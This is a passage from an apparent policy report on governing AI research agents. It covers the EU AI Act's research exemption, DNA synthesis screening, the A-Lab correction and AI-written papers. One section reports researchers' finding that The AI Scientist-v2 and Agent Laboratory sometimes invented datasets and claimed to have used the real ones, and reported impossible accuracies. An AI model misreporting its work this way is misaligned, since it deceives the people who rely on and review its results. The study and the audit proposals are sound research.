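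If the Act does apply, the company could still claim that its agent does only scientific research. Pistillo would accept this for some safety work, such as training a model with a deliberate flaw to study it, or working out what a network's internal calculations mean. But finding ways to use graphics chips more efficiently would be product-oriented, because it improves the company's ability to make products.

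These examples are sensible, but the tests behind them have weaknesses, several of which Pistillo acknowledges. Scale is a poor guide because scientific projects can be enormous, as CERN's Large Hadron Collider is. Purpose is also unreliable because a discovery about how neural networks learn may end up in a product a year later. A limit of one tonne a year has no obvious equivalent in computing. Pistillo concludes that the exemption for internal systems is narrow and that their status under the Act remains an open question.

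### A loophole and a trap

Critics attack the exemption from both sides. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and lists the research exemption among the parts of the Act that companies could exploit. It cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A company that could credibly label its system "research" would avoid both.

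Yew and colleagues take their evidence from other fields. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in international whaling rules. In the United States, companies accused of infringing patents have claimed that their profitable activities were experiments, but the courts rejected those claims, so the patent cases count against the argument. Yew and colleagues concede that they found few documented attempts to avoid the AI Act itself, which was still new when they wrote.

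Wernick and Meding think the exemption is too narrow. The first drafts of the Act contained no research exemption. Lawmakers added several during negotiations, but nobody assessed the Act's effect on academic work. Major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish code and models so that others can check them, and one conference, ICML, also requires authors to comply with the Act. A small university team with a regulated system could therefore face duties designed for Google or Meta. Wernick and Meding also warn against exemptions so generous that they weaken the duties of companies.

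Both criticisms can be right, because the exemption depends on a system's purpose and how its makers share it, not on how dangerous it is. A company that keeps a powerful research system to itself has a better claim to the exemption than a university that publishes a harmless one for inspection. This is unfortunate for science, which relies on outsiders checking results. But a blanket exemption for publication would be a poor remedy, because developers lose control over who uses a dangerous system when they release it. It would make more sense to exempt the release of low-risk research systems and keep some duties for the rest.

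A clearer definition of research would settle some of these disputes. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* notes that EU law has treated scientific research as a special case for over 30 years with little formal definition. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, says that no EU instrument defines research in its operative provisions. REACH is an exception, but the claim fairly describes EU data and copyright law.

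In November 2025, the Commission proposed a definition of scientific research for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under this definition, research could count as scientific even if it also served a commercial interest. Wyber expects an agreed definition to become a reference point for other EU laws. It would strengthen the drug company's case under the AI Act, though it would not bind a court interpreting that Act.

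### What applies instead

Recital 25 says all research must still follow recognised ethical and professional standards and other EU law. Most of that law concerns the materials, people and data in an experiment.

The EU's directive on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms is the most relevant to AI scientists that work in biology. It covers bacteria, viruses and cells in culture. Whoever is responsible for the work must assess its risks and assign it to one of four classes. Work in the two most dangerous classes cannot start without written consent from a national authority.

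Unlike the main American rules, the directive applies regardless of who funds the work. If the university and the company in the earlier animal-virus example were in the EU, both would have to classify the work, and both would probably need consent. The person responsible must also review the assessment immediately if the class may no longer be correct. This again relies on someone noticing the change.

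Other EU laws protect workers from dangerous organisms, require approval for animal experiments and clinical trials, and restrict the use of patients' data. The Commission has also proposed rules on DNA orders. A university may therefore need several permissions before its exempt AI scientist can begin a project. These laws do not generally require anyone to examine how the software chooses its experiments or whether a person can stop it.

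### The living guidelines

The Commission also gives researchers advice about the AI itself. The fourth edition of the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) appeared in October 2026. It sets out four principles:

- Consider whether AI is the right tool for the task.
- Keep accountability with the researchers who use it and their institutions.
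- Protect confidential material.
- Disclose the use of AI.

Researchers remain responsible for their scientific output, including anything that an AI tool generated.

Research organisations and funders each have their own chapter in the guidelines. The first edition, in 2024, asked organisations to train their staff, monitor how they used generative AI and, where possible, provide tools that the organisation controlled. It asked funders to be open about their own use of AI and to require the same of applicants. The fourth edition gives more detailed advice on AI in peer review and in the evaluation of funding proposals, according to the European Commission's announcement, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026).

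Guidance on agentic AI is also new. The guidelines describe agents as systems that perceive and act on their surroundings with a degree of autonomy, using tools to reach particular goals. That description fits most AI scientists. According to the Commission's notice, greater autonomy makes oversight, accountability and reliability more important, and the guidelines apply the same principles to agents as to simpler tools. A researcher whose agent runs several thousand experiments would therefore be responsible for all of them, including any false results, but would still need a practical way to find those results.

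By their own terms, the guidelines are not binding, and legal requirements and funders' own rules take precedence over them. They encourage institutions to adapt the recommendations to their circumstances, so a university could make them binding through its staff rules, or a funder through its grant terms.

### RAISE

The EU can make such grants through RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), a virtual institute meant to pool computing power, data, expertise and money for researchers who use or develop AI. The Commission launched the pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme.

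RAISE promotes AI in science and does not regulate it, but Horizon Europe money comes with conditions. Applicants must assess the ethical issues in their proposals, including those that AI raises, and the Commission can refer serious cases to outside experts. The grant agreement makes ethical and research integrity standards binding, and a team that breaks them can lose funding. A university that builds an AI scientist with this money may therefore face closer scrutiny from its funder than from the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

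## Screening DNA orders and experiments before they run

An AI scientist that works on genes needs DNA, and most laboratories buy it from companies that make it to order. The customer sends a sequence as text and receives the DNA by post. Very different experiments require this purchase, whoever designed them and whichever AI law applies, so it is a convenient point for a check. Synthesis screening checks orders at this stage, while the provider can still refuse to make the DNA.

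### How a provider checks an order

Companies began screening before any government asked them to. In 2002, scientists in New York State showed that they could build infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how Blue Heron Biotech, an American DNA company, agreed to try a screening program called Blackwatch at about that time. The program compared orders with sequences from pathogens and toxins on the US government's select agent list without sending the customer's design to an outside database, and a person had to follow up on any match.

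Providers still largely divide screening between software and human specialists. Software looks for "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds one, a specialist works out what the DNA encodes and whether the match matters. Often it doesn't, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives, and vaccine developers have good reasons to order parts of viruses.

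The provider also has to check the customer. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, found that the guidance issued in 2024 and 2025 agreed on five practices:

- Screen more rigorously when an order contains a sequence of concern.
- Verify the identity of every customer.
- Verify that anyone ordering a sequence of concern is a legitimate customer.
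- Verify that the customer has a legitimate use for it.
- Check resellers and other intermediaries in the supply chain.

The last practice matters for AI scientists because a cloud laboratory that buys DNA for its customers is an intermediary. The DNA company may know the laboratory well but nothing about the person or model that designed the sequence.

The provider usually makes the final decision on whether to fill the order, ask for more evidence, refuse, or report the customer to the authorities. It has less freedom with a few sequences, because American law treats the genomes of some select agent viruses as select agents themselves, which nobody may possess without government authorisation. In other cases the provider has to use its judgement, and Carter and colleagues say the guidance is still ambiguous about how much checking is enough and how to reach a decision. Reporting is also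 awkward for a company that has promised to protect its customers' intellectual property.

In 2009 the DNA synthesis industry argued over whether it needed human reviewers. A group founded by German firms drafted a code under which software would compare each order with a public database of known sequences and an expert would judge the closest match. This was thorough but expensive, and falling DNA prices left little money to pay the experts. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check against a list of concerning sequences. It was faster and cheaper, but critics said it was less effective than what many firms already did, and its supporters had withdrawn it by September. Operators of automated laboratories now face similar pressure because the cost of experiments is falling faster than the cost of expert review.

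That November, GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its shared protocol covers sequences, customers, record keeping and reporting to the authorities, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

### The new American policy

The United States government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) made screening a condition of federal funding through its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Providers were to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the individual letters of DNA or RNA) from April 2025. The threshold was due to fall to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. President Trump's May 2025 order on biological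 research interrupted this schedule by telling OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. It applies to anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. These researchers will have to use "Adherent Suppliers" for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the benchtop machines that make them. Suppliers must run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm each customer's identity, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep their records for at least eight years. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

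Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly certified their own compliance. Now NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules could lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

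The policy also covers benchtop machines, which make DNA inside the laboratory without an order to a supplier. Apart from limited offline use, a new machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. This is close to an approval gate run by software. It would suit a laboratory like AutoDNA, which makes its own DNA, but AutoDNA is in Shanghai, where the American policy doesn't apply.

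Experts interviewed by *Science* mostly welcomed the policy but saw problems, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried about benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back or replace them. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found some important terms vague and expected a lot of extra work for biosafety officers.

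The largest gap, again, is that the policy covers only people with federal funding. An estimated 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has none. The privately funded virus laboratory in the earlier example could still buy from any supplier willing to sell to it.

### The bill to cover everyone

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would close most of that gap. It would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and every maker or reseller of synthesis machines, regardless of how their customers are funded.

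The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would then have to update them at least every two years. It would list the sequences of concern and would audit providers, including through mock attacks at random intervals. The Attorney General could sue violators for damages of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation. The bill sensibly leaves the department to set the minimum sequence length, since a figure written into a statute would be hard to change as the technology improves.

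For a new regulation, the bill has unusual support. In June 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and executives of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in this because a check at the DNA supplier reduces the need for their models to block misuse. NTI wants Congress to combine the Senate bill with a similar House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

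### Rules in other jurisdictions

The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The requirement would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU (Mehta and Hopkins, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). Member states would audit providers, and penalties could reach 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Benchtop synthesis machines would need built-in screening. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027, but the screening rules have to wait for agreement on the rest of the Act. Ministers were still debating the Act in June 2026, when they disagreed over extending drug monopolies (Euronews, *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate*, 2026).

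The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance in October 2024 on checking sequences and customers, handling suspicious orders and screening on benchtop machines. New Zealand has proposed compulsory screening in a gene technology bill, but the bill has stalled because of a dispute over genetically modified organisms.

Mehta and Hopkins report that China is the largest market without national guidance on synthesis screening. China's Biosecurity Law regulates risky research and work with pathogens, so a customer may need permission for the experiment even if nobody checks the DNA order. Some large Chinese suppliers, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen orders.

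The international standard ISO 20688-2, published in 2024, requires producers to have a biorisk management system that includes screening sequences and customers. As *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains, it is a private standard, so it binds a company only if a law, a contract or the company's own commitment requires compliance.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Who enforces it? |
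|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | Yes, for recipients of federal life-science funding, in stages until October 2027 | NIST tests screeners and suppliers; funding agencies can withdraw money |
| US Senate bill | Not yet; it would cover all suppliers to the American market | The Commerce Department and the Attorney General |
| EU Biotech Act | Not yet; it would cover all suppliers and manufacturers in the EU | Member states |
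| UK guidance | No | Nobody |
| China | No national synthesis screening rule | Nobody at the point of sale |
| Industry consortium's protocol | Only through membership | The consortium and its members |
| ISO 20688-2 | Only if a law or contract requires it | Whoever imposes that requirement |

### Where the rules agree and differ

Governments and industry now largely agree that DNA providers should check both the sequence and the customer, look harder at risky orders and keep records. The American, European and British documents also extend screening to benchtop DNA synthesizers.

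Providers and regulators have not agreed on what counts as dangerous. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that they use different lists, length thresholds and rules for escalating a case, so similar orders can be treated differently. Under the American policy, screening starts at 50 nucleotides. ISO 20688-2 covers gene fragments, genes and whole genomes, while a companion standard covers strands of up to about 250 bases. The EU won't have a final threshold until its legislators agree on the Act. A British company or a consortium member that wants federally funded American customers will have to screen from 50 nucleotides, whatever British or consortium guidance recommends.

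Companies also find it hard to warn each other about a customer. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for legal protection for companies that share information about suspicious orders. Mistrust between the United States and China makes sharing across borders even harder, although companies in both countries follow the consortium's protocol.

Market pressure may align screening practices sooner than diplomacy does. American customers buy about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to follow American rules to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that such rules could therefore reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. This estimate seems optimistic, because a foreign company could screen only its American orders unless the rules required it to screen every customer.

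### Costs, false alarms and missed orders

Screening costs money, and companies that skip it can offer lower prices and faster delivery. This is a problem for voluntary screening, but AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal rule would remove the disadvantage for careful companies. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) adds that many leading American firms already meet the standards in the Senate bill. Small companies have more reason to worry because they have fewer orders over which to spread the cost of compliance. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that independent screening services and public NIST standards would help, because small suppliers wouldn't have to build their own systems.

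False alarms are a harder problem. If a provider handles 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, staff will have about 1,000 false alarms to investigate. At half an hour each, these will take about 500 hours, and the malicious order will be easy to miss among them. Lowering the threshold to 50 nucleotides could increase false alarms, because short sequences are more likely to resemble something dangerous by coincidence.

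The Senate bill tries to limit the burden by exempting clearly harmless products from customer screening and allowing faster review for established institutions. Faster review depends on universities knowing what their researchers, and increasingly their researchers' AI agents, order. A university with an automated laboratory should probably have to show that it tracks these orders before it qualifies for faster review.

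Many providers are outside any scheme. Zakaria and colleagues cite data showing that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and large companies presumably handle a disproportionate share of orders, so the figure exaggerates the gap, though the gap is still large. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries said the companies they used did little or no screening, mainly because few of those countries have clear rules. Zakaria and colleagues want governments to start with basic checks and subsidised tools, because requiring the most advanced methods immediately could drive smaller providers away.

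More worryingly, companies inside the schemes also miss things. In one test, researchers posed as a customer, and most of the providers they approached, including most of the consortium's members, supplied material that screening is supposed to stop. A company's statement that it follows a protocol is therefore weak evidence that its screening works, which is the best argument for the new American system of independent testing. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 that would go some way towards fixing this. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, while legitimate customers still get their DNA cheaply and easily.

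AI models can also design proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence, which makes them harder to screen for. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs that their developers had updated to catch such proteins. Two performed robustly even on short sequences, and upgrades improved the other two. These results are reassuring about redesigned versions of known threats. A protein unlike anything in the database would be harder to catch, and screeners would need to predict what it does from its sequence alone. The Senate bill would have NIST do research on models that make such predictions.

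### Screening whole experiments

Even perfect DNA screening would miss some dangerous work. Gronvall points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch, and she regards screening as one of many tools. A laboratory may also already have a dangerous organism in its freezer. Screening the experiments themselves, as James Zou proposed in his commentary on AutoDNA, could catch some of this work.

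Automated laboratories are well suited to screening experiments before they run. A cloud laboratory receives the whole procedure as code before any robot moves, so a reviewer can see the organisms, reagents and steps as well as the DNA. Fox and Martens (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, recommend that institutions set up safety governance before they buy the equipment and work on biosecurity at every later stage. None of the rules in the table above requires anyone to check procedures before they run. The rules cover the supply of DNA and the machines that make it, but a cloud laboratory's customer may be asking for something else.

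When an experiment is submitted, software could first run any DNA sequences through the same kind of screener that suppliers use, compare the organisms and toxins with official lists, and check that the laboratory has suitable containment. A biosafety officer would then review anything the software flagged or couldn't classify.

Screening software would be much less reliable for experiments than it is for DNA orders. It can compare an order with a long list of known dangerous sequences, but there is no equally precise list of dangerous experiments. American dual-use policy defines much of the work it covers by what the experiment could produce, and recognising that in advance takes a biologist who understands the whole project. A language model could help by summarising the procedure and pointing out possible hazards. But the trial of model review in the Ginkgo project was inconclusive, so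 nobody should rely on a model to spot dangerous designs.

The laboratory would also need to vet its users. The five practices for DNA customers transfer fairly easily, but a named person would also have to take responsibility for anything an AI agent submits. Vetting has to be cheap and quick, since Ginkgo charges as little as $39 for a run and no customer would accept hours of checks each time. It would make more sense to vet each customer once, recheck occasionally and focus the remaining effort on unusual requests.

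Access tiers would allow this. One possible arrangement is:

| Type of experiment | Example | Checks before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | A harmless protein made with fixed reagents and protocols | A verified account and automatic checks |
| Moderate risk | The customer's own DNA in harmless bacteria | Sequence screening and proof of a legitimate institution and purpose |
| High risk | A pathogen, a toxin or work that might make an organism more dangerous | Approval from a biosafety committee and a person's authorisation at the laboratory |

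GPT-5's protein experiments at Ginkgo would have been in the first tier and could have run almost as quickly as they did. If the model had requested a new sequence in place of the harmless DNA, the project would have moved to the second tier, and the software would have paused it for screening. Someone has to set the boundaries between tiers, and customers will press to have their own work placed in the first.

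Existing biosafety committees could review the high-risk work. A laboratory could ask for the committee's approval with each project and have its software stop any design outside the approved limits, rather than rely on the lead scientist to notice a change.

The arrangement would work best for a university's own shared laboratory, where the committee, the robots and most of the users belong to one institution. A private customer may have no committee, but the cloud laboratory could require approval from one in its contract. But the committees would need more staff. Esvelt already expects the DNA policy to increase biosafety officers' work, and a federal policy on high-risk life-science research, released in July 2026, adds to the demands on institutions. Its principles include holding researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such work, according to Nextgov's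 *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

Companies may object that a full protocol reveals far more about their plans than a DNA order does. Cloud laboratories, which have to see the protocol anyway, could partly address this by running the automatic checks themselves and showing outside reviewers only the flagged parts. A bigger problem is that submission screening covers only people who use someone else's laboratory. A company with its own robots would be reviewing itself unless the law required an outside check.

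Any such scheme would also need testing, and Turner recommends testing AI agents and laboratory instruments together. An inspector could submit a realistic experiment that the laboratory should refuse and check whether the robots start running it.

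## Checking what AI scientists report: the A-Lab dispute and AI-written papers

Screening can stop a dangerous experiment, but someone still has to check whether the results of permitted experiments are true. The best-known dispute over such results concerns the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023, its makers reported in Nature that it had produced 41 "novel" compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists soon argued that none was new, and in January 2026 Nature published a correction.

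### How the A-Lab identified a product

The A-Lab makes inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 58 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. For each target, software trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders, and a second model chose the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground up the product. If the target made up no more than half of the product, another program picked a better recipe based on the compounds that had formed instead.

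All of this depended on knowing what had formed. The A-Lab used powder X-ray diffraction, which relies on the fact that layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles. Bragg's law gives the angles:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the spacing between the layers and θ is the angle at which the beam meets them. The reflected intensity, measured over a range of angles, has a series of peaks. Their positions give the spacings, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. To identify a material, a chemist can compare its pattern with those of known compounds.

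The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so the team calculated the pattern each predicted crystal should give. Machine-learning models then estimated which compounds were in the powder and in what proportions. Another program checked these estimates by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. The software passed the result straight to the program that planned the next experiment.

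### What the outside chemists found

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised problems with the analysis on social media soon after the A-Lab paper appeared. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University for a full re-examination. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 43 claimed compounds, including two that people had finished by hand. It found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 compounds that the original paper classed as full successes.

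| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The team had fitted a different crystal structure from the one it predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were in the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The identification was right, but other chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

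The most common error was mistaking a known disordered compound for a new ordered one. In many of the predicted crystals, two metals each had their own fixed positions, while in the corresponding known compounds the same metals share positions at random. This error could occur because the database of predictions contained only ordered crystals, which are far easier to handle in calculations.

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the compounds finished by hand, shows how a chemist can tell an ordered crystal from a random mixture. The predicted ordered crystal should give a peak at about 21.1°, but the measured pattern has no such peak. The length of the crystal's repeating unit also points to a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a kind of material chemists have studied for years. That length is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. In a mixture with three parts magnesium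 to one part nickel, it should be a quarter of the way from the first value to the second, or about 4.203, which is the value in the A-Lab's own file.

In other cases, X-rays could not show whether the lab had made the predicted compound or a known one. For example, the predicted ordered compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen has almost the same X-ray pattern as a known disordered one, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally.

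Leeman and colleagues traced these mistakes to looking only for confirmation. The software checked whether the target could explain the pattern, but not whether known compounds could explain it equally well. The team concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and did not claim that their fits were definitive, but the missing peak in Mg₃NiO₄ doesn't depend on a fine judgement about fit.

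### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve by itself. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it does not justify the word "novel" in the paper's title. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told the magazine that the approach deserved publication at a high level, but a knowledgeable human was still needed to determine what the machine had made.

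The formal correction came on January 19, 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also re-analysed the patterns by hand, and referees reviewed that work. The re-analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and was inconclusive for the other four. They dropped another compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake.

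The A-Lab team retitled its paper *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* and lowered the reported success rate from 71% to 63%, or 36 of 57 targets. The corrected paper says that many samples contain prominent by-products. It also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, which explains how the A-Lab could make 36 of its targets without discovering any new materials. The paper no longer claims 41 new materials, but the team and its critics still seem to disagree about how good some of the identifications were.

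Nature's referees had spent up to five months on the original paper without stopping that claim. The correction then took almost 26 months, while the laboratory run had lasted 17 days. Other publications have repeated the original figure, either before the correction or since, and correcting the original paper doesn't change those that cite it. The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, for example, credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds.

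### What the Berkeley group does differently

The A-Lab's makers have since built software that addresses the critics' main complaint. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that tries many combinations of known compounds and reports every combination that fits a pattern well. A person can then see that a supposedly new compound might be a mixture of known ones, and choose another measurement to find out which it is.

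In a test on 20 powders from reactions in the A-Lab, Dara's best answer accounted for all the peaks in 15 patterns. A human expert did so for 16, and a widely used commercial program for seven. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so their results aren't independent. An identification can also account for every peak and still be wrong, so it matters that Dara lists the alternatives.

A newer version of the laboratory works in a sealed box of nitrogen, so it can handle materials that air would spoil. GPT-5 proposes the experiments, looks for results that don't match those of similar samples, and suggests why. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes 352 samples of possible battery materials made in this laboratory. People still seal the samples for the X-ray machine. To count as a success, a sample must have the right crystal structure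 and, in a separate measurement, conduct lithium ions well.

By that stricter test, the success rate rose from one of the first 75 samples that the agents proposed (1.33%) to four of the last 75 (5.33%). Four is far fewer than 41 in 17 days, but an outside laboratory could check the result by measuring four powders.

### AI-written papers in peer review

The A-Lab's paper had human authors who could answer questions about it. Other systems now also write their own papers, and their developers have used peer review to find out how good the results are.

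In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it before publication, as planned. Sakana's staff had chosen the three from a larger batch, and they judged that none of the three would have met the standard of the main conference.

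The company Autoscience Institute ran a similar trial with its system, Carl. Reviewers accepted three of Carl's four papers without knowing that an AI system had written them, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. People had contributed to the papers to varying degrees.

These trials show that AI systems can write papers that experts find acceptable, at least in machine learning. Seven papers are far too few to estimate how often that happens, especially since the developers chose which ones to submit. People also contributed to Carl's papers, so it is hard to know how far the reviews reflect the AI's work. And acceptance is weak evidence that a result is true, because reviewers normally judge the written account and seldom rerun the experiments.

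Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues examined the work behind AI-written papers by giving research tasks to The AI Scientist-v2 and to Agent Laboratory, a system from the chip company AMD and Johns Hopkins University. On one task, The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100%, which was impossible because the researchers had added noise to the data. If someone flips a fifth of the labels in a yes-or-no dataset at random, for example, even a perfect method will match only about 80% of the labels.

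Both systems seemed to sometimes invent a dataset, run the analysis on it and then write in the paper that they had used the original. A referee who saw only the paper would have read about an excellent result on a real dataset. Shah therefore wants journals and conferences to examine the code and logs of AI-generated research. His team has written a program that looks for such problems, including selective reporting of good results.

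### The verification gap

Most developers do not publish enough for anyone to carry out the audit Shah recommends. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what a reviewer could inspect for 24 systems, most of which do research in computing. Developers had released the code for 20 of the systems (83%). They had released the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or execution traces (step-by-step logs) needed to reproduce a run for only nine. Developers also reported some method of checking that the findings were new for nine systems.

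Ding and colleagues call the difference between what these systems can produce and what others can check the "verification gap". Code alone doesn't close this gap, because readers also need to know how many attempts came before the published one. Suppose a system tests 20 worthless ideas, each with an independent 5% chance of appearing to work. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A paper that describes only that idea will look sound, and its code will run.

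The survey also covers nine systems that work in a fully closed loop. In seven, the check inside the loop was only a mechanical rerun. The developers of another claimed to have validated its results, but without an outside check. Only one, which predates language-model agents, had external validation. These figures are rough, and less secure than the finding about seeds and traces, because the people who classified the systems agreed less often about autonomy and novelty than about which files were public.

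A practical rule follows from this. A laboratory can safely give a system more autonomy when it can cheaply check what the system produces. Three kinds of result show how much the cost varies:

| Result | How someone can check it | Main cost | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | A proof checker such as Lean tests every step | Writing the proof in formal language | A formal statement that differs from the question people meant to ask |
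| Simulation | Another team reruns the code with the same data and seeds, then varies the assumptions | Computing time and a careful reading of the code | A model that doesn't match the real world |
| Laboratory result | Another laboratory repeats the experiment and uses a second kind of measurement | Materials, equipment, skilled staff and time | An error that both laboratories share, such as a wrong reference pattern |

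Proofs can be checked so reliably that a system can work unattended and discard its own failures. A person has to read the theorem and its definitions but doesn't need to follow every step of the proof to know that it is correct. Checking a simulation takes more judgement, because rerunning the code would expose an invented dataset but not equations that leave out something important.

Repeating all 352 of the newer A-Lab's samples would take about 26 days of heating, even with both furnaces always full, because each furnace holds up to six samples and a heating cycle takes 21 hours on average. A supervisor would have to choose a few samples to repeat, and should choose them before seeing which ones the system rates highest.

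Having another language model check the work is cheaper, but Ding and colleagues rank a model's opinion near the bottom of their list of types of evidence. They cite a finding by the makers of ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent, that GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish correct results from flawed ones. Today's models are much stronger, but a model with the same weaknesses as the one that did the work will still miss the same errors.

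### Validation as the bottleneck

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, similarly argues that AI agents have made ideas easy to generate while testing them remains slow and expensive, and that this gap is widening in most fields.

The company's best-known example comes from Imperial College London, where the microbiologist José Penadés had led nearly ten years of research into how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's hypothesis-generating agent, returned five possible explanations within two days, and the first was the one his team had reached but not published. Penadés could recognise the right answer immediately because he had already done the experiments. Another scientist would have needed years of work to test the same five plausible ideas.

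In a second example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his choices helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. This is an impressive result from only five drugs, and it took laboratory tests to show which list was better.

Thang Luong, who led the company's work on the proof-writing agent Aletheia, expects mathematics to face "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true, but mathematicians still need time to understand it and decide whether it matters.

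Google DeepMind wants governments to open existing research facilities to people testing AI-generated ideas, and to pay for more automated laboratories. It also wants referees to have AI agents, starting with tasks such as finding errors. The company builds agents that would benefit from these measures, so it has an interest in the public spending it recommends. More automated laboratories would shorten the wait for measurements, but they would not have prevented the A-Lab dispute, because the A-Lab had plenty of measurements and misinterpreted them.

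### Rationing human attention

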